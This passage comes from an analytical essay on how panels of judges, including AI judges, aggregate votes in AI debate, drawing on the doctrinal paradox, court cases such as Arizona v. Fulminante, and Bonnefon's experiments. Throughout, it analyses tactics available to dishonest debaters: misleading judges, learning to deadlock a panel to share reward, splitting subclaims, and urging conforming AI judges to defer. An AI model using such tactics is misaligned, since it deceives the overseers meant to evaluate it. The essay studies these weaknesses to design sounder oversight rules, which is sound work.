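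A cautious panel might give no verdict when it gets the warning. Each debater then has to satisfy the harder of the two rules to win, but only the easier one to avoid losing. On the earlier panel of five judges who all opposed the plan, the proponent needed three opinion changes under the conclusion-based rule and one under the premise-based rule. That one change now produces only a deadlock. On the panel that supported the plan 3–2, the opponent can also force a deadlock with one change, but defeating the plan takes two.

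The next table uses the same nine judges as before. Each has an 80% chance of accepting each of a good plan's three subclaims and a 50% chance of accepting each of a bad plan's. A dishonest debater again shifts those chances by 8.6 points.

| | Approved | No verdict | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan, honest debate | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Good plan, dishonest opponent | 20% | 58% | 23% |
| Bad plan, honest debate | 0.25% | 12% | 87.5% |
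| Bad plan, dishonest proponent | 2% | 33% | 65% |

The dishonest proponent rarely wins outright but nearly triples the chance of a deadlock. If training splits the reward equally when the judges reach no verdict, a debater with a losing case has good reason to learn to divide them. Rewarding neither debater would remove that incentive, but it would also penalise an honest debater whose opponent confused the panel, and the game would no longer be zero-sum.

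When a panel has to decide whether a plan goes ahead, withholding a verdict still affects the outcome. If the plan needs the panel's approval, it is blocked, as it would be under the conclusion-based rule. If the plan goes ahead unless the panel stops it, the result is the same as under the premise-based rule. The panel avoids choosing between the two rules only if someone else then makes the decision.

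### Reopening the debate

The warning could also lead to another round of argument. In the contract case, Judge A doubts the breach, Judge B doubts the contract's validity and Judge C accepts both. The plaintiff can win under both rules by persuading A about the breach or B about the contract. The defendant can do so by reversing any one of the four "yes" votes on the subclaims, and so has four ways to win with a single change, compared with the plaintiff's two.

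Showing the debaters the ballots would tell them which judge to target. The panel also needs a limit on the number of rounds and a rule for what happens when it reaches that limit. The debater favoured by that rule only has to keep the judges divided until then. More argument may not improve the judges' opinions, since Elasky and colleagues found that rounds after the opening critique added nothing.

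Letting the judges vote to reopen the debate creates another difficulty, because with three options there may be no majority. *The Mechanics of Judicial Vote Switching* describes *Green Tree v. Bazzle*, a 2003 U.S. Supreme Court case in which four justices wanted to send the case back, three wanted to reverse the lower court and one wanted to uphold it. No result had a majority until the ninth justice, Stevens, voted.

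Replacing the judges works better, at least in theory. Suppose a new panel of nine hears the debate each time the votes disagree, until one panel's votes agree. The good plan then passes 90% of the time and the bad plan 0.3%, close to what the better of the two rules achieves for each plan (94% for the good one and 0.25% for the bad one). The good plan needs 1.7 panels on average. A dishonest opponent who misleads every panel still cuts the good plan's chance of passing to 46%, but a dishonest proponent raises the bad plan's chance to only 3%.

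These figures assume that each new panel is independent of the last, but nine more copies of the same model, reading the same transcript, would probably disagree in the same way.

### Requiring larger majorities

A panel can prevent the conflict by requiring more votes for each subclaim. If a claim has *k* subclaims, the share of judges who accept each one must exceed 1 − 1/(2*k*), which is 75% for two subclaims, 83% for three and 95% for ten. Fewer than 1/(2*k*) of the judges then reject any given subclaim. Even if every rejection comes from a different judge, fewer than *k* × 1/(2*k*), or half, of the judges reject at least one subclaim. The remaining majority accept every subclaim and therefore the root claim.

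For the plan, a panel of nine would need eight votes on each subclaim, because seven votes is only 78%. A panel of five would need to be unanimous. Any plan that passes would also win a majority vote on approval, but many plans with majority support would fail. The good plan in the table would pass only 8% of the time.

This rule makes things easy for a dishonest opponent, who needs only two of the nine judges to share a doubt. If all nine start by accepting everything, the opponent has to change two judges' minds, compared with five under either of the ordinary rules. Giving more weight to confident judges doesn't solve the problem either, since weighted majorities can contradict one another. It also barely changed the results in Carro and colleagues' groups of three.

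*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) allows a different threshold for every claim and every denial. To guarantee consistent judgments from a panel of *n* judges, the thresholds in any minimally inconsistent set of *z* claims must add up to more than *n*(*z* − 1). For the plan, that set consists of the three subclaims and "do not approve", so with nine judges the four thresholds must total at least 28. If five votes are enough to reject the plan, the thresholds for the subclaims must total at least 23. A designer could require eight votes that the plan would work, eight that it is fair and seven that it is affordable.

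If every claim has the same threshold *m*, the condition becomes the formula given earlier, *m* > *n* − *n*/*z*, which requires seven votes out of nine. But if accepting or rejecting a claim takes seven votes, any claim with three to six supporters stays undecided. A vote on approving the good plan would end without a decision 82% of the time, and an opponent who would otherwise be certain to lose could prevent a verdict with only three dissenting judges.

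Some of these gaps are awkward to explain, as when the panel accepts every subclaim but not the plan that follows from them. The panel then violates what Dietrich and List call deductive closure, the requirement to accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts. They prove that if at least one minimally inconsistent set of claims has more than two members, using the same acceptance threshold for every claim guarantees deductive closure only if that threshold is unanimity.

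### Settling one claim at a time

A panel can also vote on the claims in sequence and let each decision bind the later ones. In the contract case, if the court first finds a valid contract and then a breach, the defendant must pay. If the court starts with damages, it refuses them 2–1. If it then finds the contract valid, it must find that there was no breach, although two of the three judges think there was.

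In Dietrich and List's example, a government of three must decide whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether action is right if and only if the country has such weapons. Majorities believe that the country doesn't have the weapons, that action is right only if it does, and that the government should act. If the ministers first settle the principle and whether the country has the weapons, they must decide not to act. They must instead conclude that the country has the weapons, which most of them don't believe, if they start with the principle and the decision to act.

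Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the verdict, and a debater would gain by arguing about which claim should come first. Dietrich and List show that when every claim has the same threshold *m*, the order can reverse a verdict unless *m* > *n* − *n*/*z*. For agendas like this one, preventing the order from having any effect requires unanimity. Sequential voting guarantees consistency, but protecting it from whoever controls the order brings back supermajorities and their drawbacks.

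### The closest consistent verdict

Some computer scientists who study how to merge conflicting databases take another approach, which Mongin describes as distance-based. The panel considers every consistent set of verdicts, counts how many of the judges' individual opinions each one contradicts, and adopts the set with the lowest total. For the contract case, the counts are:

| Possible verdicts | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Total |
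|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, breached, damages | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Valid, not breached, no damages | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Not valid, breached, no damages | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not valid, not breached, no damages | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The first three rows tie, and they are also the results that voting in sequence can produce. The method rules out only the last row, so the court still needs another way to decide whether the defendant pays.

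When every subclaim of a conjunctive claim passes but the root claim fails, the panel can find the closest consistent verdict by overturning the narrowest majority, whether it is on a subclaim or the root claim. The three judges who each found a different fault in the plan passed each subclaim 2–1 and voted 0–3 on approval. Their panel would reject the plan and overturn one of the subclaims, with a tie over which. Larger panels have fewer ties. The nine judges voted 7–2 on each subclaim and 3–6 on approval. The approval vote was the narrowest, so their panel would overturn it and approve the plan.

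The verdict on the root claim always matches that of at least one of the two original rules, so the effort a debater needs to win lies between what those rules require. In the nine-judge case, the opponent would have to change three opinions to defeat the plan under the premise-based rule, but only one when the panel overturns the narrowest majority. If the opponent convinces one of the plan's three supporters that it is unfair, the vote on fairness becomes 6–3 and the vote on approval 2–7. Fairness now has the narrowest majority, so the panel overturns it and rejects the plan. A proponent who controls the list of subclaims can turn a rejection into an approval by splitting the weakest subclaim into parts that pass comfortably.

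Mongin points out that these methods violate independence, so by Dietrich and List's earlier theorem judges can sometimes gain by lying. The designer also has to decide how much each claim counts. If opinions on damages count double, the four rows of the table rise to 6, 5, 5 and 6, so the defendant no longer has to pay. The method gives the same verdict as the conclusion-based rule when the root claim has enough weight, and as the premise-based rule when it has very little.

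### Letting the judges choose

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), one justice changed the result by accepting a finding he disagreed with. While Oreste Fulminante was in prison, other inmates suspected him of murdering a child. A fellow inmate, who was a paid FBI informant, offered to protect him in return for the truth, and Fulminante confessed to killing his stepdaughter. An Arizona court later sentenced him to death for the murder, but the state's supreme court ordered a new trial without that confession.

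The justices had to decide whether the informant had coerced the confession, whether the use of a coerced confession could ever be a harmless error, and whether it was harmless in this case. The last column of the table follows from their answers:

| Justices | Coerced? | Can the error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
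| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no view given | no |
| Total | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 3–5 | no, 4–5 |

If each justice had voted for the outcome that followed from his or her own views, the conviction would have stood. Kennedy still thought the confession was voluntary, but he accepted the majority's finding of coercion to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a capital case. He also agreed with another majority that the error was not harmless, so he voted for a new trial, creating a 5–4 majority for one. His vote moved the Court from the conclusion-based result to the premise-based one.

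A proponent who has won every subclaim but expects to lose the vote on approval could seek the same kind of deference by urging a wavering judge to respect the panel's findings. The judge could agree without changing any opinion about the plan, so this tactic wouldn't show up in the earlier counts of opinion changes. It might work well on AI judges, which tended to conform in Carro and colleagues' discussions. Keeping the subclaim votes secret until everyone has voted on approval would make the tactic harder to use.

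The method of counting has probably mattered in many other cases. *The Doctrinal Paradox & International Law* (Chilton and Tingley, 2012) quotes John Rogers's estimate that the method might have changed the result in well over a hundred Supreme Court cases and would certainly have done so in 20 or 30.

Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use. Before voting, the judges would discuss whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, how serious the consequences are, and how the decision would affect lower courts and the court's own work.

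Nash, in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts*, objects that judges may disagree about the voting method as much as about the case. He also wants the method to depend on the circumstances, but with clearer distinctions and a procedure for settling disputes over which method applies.

If judges care only about the outcome and know how the others have voted, the metavote may just repeat the vote on the root claim. In the contract case, A and B oppose damages and would choose the conclusion-based rule, while C would choose the premise-based rule. The conclusion-based rule wins 2–1 and the defendant pays nothing. The same happens whenever the two rules disagree, because the majority on the root claim can always choose the rule that produces the outcome it prefers.

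### Which rule people prefer

Experiments by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon suggest that people's choice of voting method depends on the result it gives. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), he told 1,092 people about seven administrators choosing an employee for a post that required someone both young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. The participants said whether the administrators should vote on each criterion or on the whole profile.

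When nobody wanted the post, 35% preferred separate votes, which would have forced the employee to take it, compared with 50% when the post was highly sought after. In versions where the second requirement was strong management experience, which young people seldom have, support for separate votes was 42% for the unwanted post and 52% for the sought-after one. People generally found a single vote simpler, and this was more closely related to their preference than either of the other factors.

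In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) showed that a change of wording could reverse the preferred verdict. He showed 260 people the same pattern of opinions twice, first about whether an employee was "competent and motivated" and later about whether an employee was "incompetent and unmotivated". In the first case, separate votes on the two traits would give a favourable verdict, and 61% of people chose it. In the second, separate votes would give an unfavourable verdict, and only 45% chose it.

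A second experiment with 244 other people found a similar reversal for disjunctive claims. The positive wording always came first, so Bonnefon can't rule out an order effect. His participants were also choosing how to count other people's opinions and had not watched a debate. Still, a debater who can influence the choice of method after the vote might gain by describing one result as kinder.

Bonnefon also cites earlier evidence for discussing the subclaims first. Juries that began with the evidence worked more carefully and were more satisfied than those that began with their preferred verdicts. In another experiment, people overruled by their group accepted its judgment more readily after discussing the separate issues. Those benefits come from the discussion, so a panel could get them and still vote on the whole claim.

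### Choosing by the cost of each error

If the designer has to choose one of the two rules, they can compare how much harm each kind of error does, as in the contract case. Suppose the nine judges from the first table see equal numbers of good and bad plans in honest debates. The rules disagree on 41% of the good plans and 12% of the bad ones, so the conclusion-based rule does less harm only if approving a bad plan is more than about 3.4 times as bad as rejecting a good one.

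This break-even point falls from 3.4 to about 1.3 if every bad plan has a proponent who misleads the judges as before, so the conclusion-based rule becomes preferable even when approving a bad plan is only slightly worse than rejecting a good one. If every good plan has a dishonest opponent instead, the break-even point rises to about 4.7. With honest debaters but five bad plans for every good one, it falls to about 0.7, and the conclusion-based rule is better even if the two errors are equally harmful.

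None of these inputs depends on how a particular panel votes, so the designer can estimate them and fix the rule before the debate starts. The rule can vary with the kind of claim. For example, a claim that a system is safe to release might need a majority for the whole claim, while a claim about a minor, easily reversed change might need only a majority for each subclaim. Chilton and Tingley found that international courts had no procedures for cases in which the two methods conflict, and urged the courts' designers to weigh a fixed method against a flexible one. An advantage of a fixed method in AI debate is that neither debater can argue for a different one after seeing the votes. The designer would also have to decide in advance who may split or merge the subclaims.
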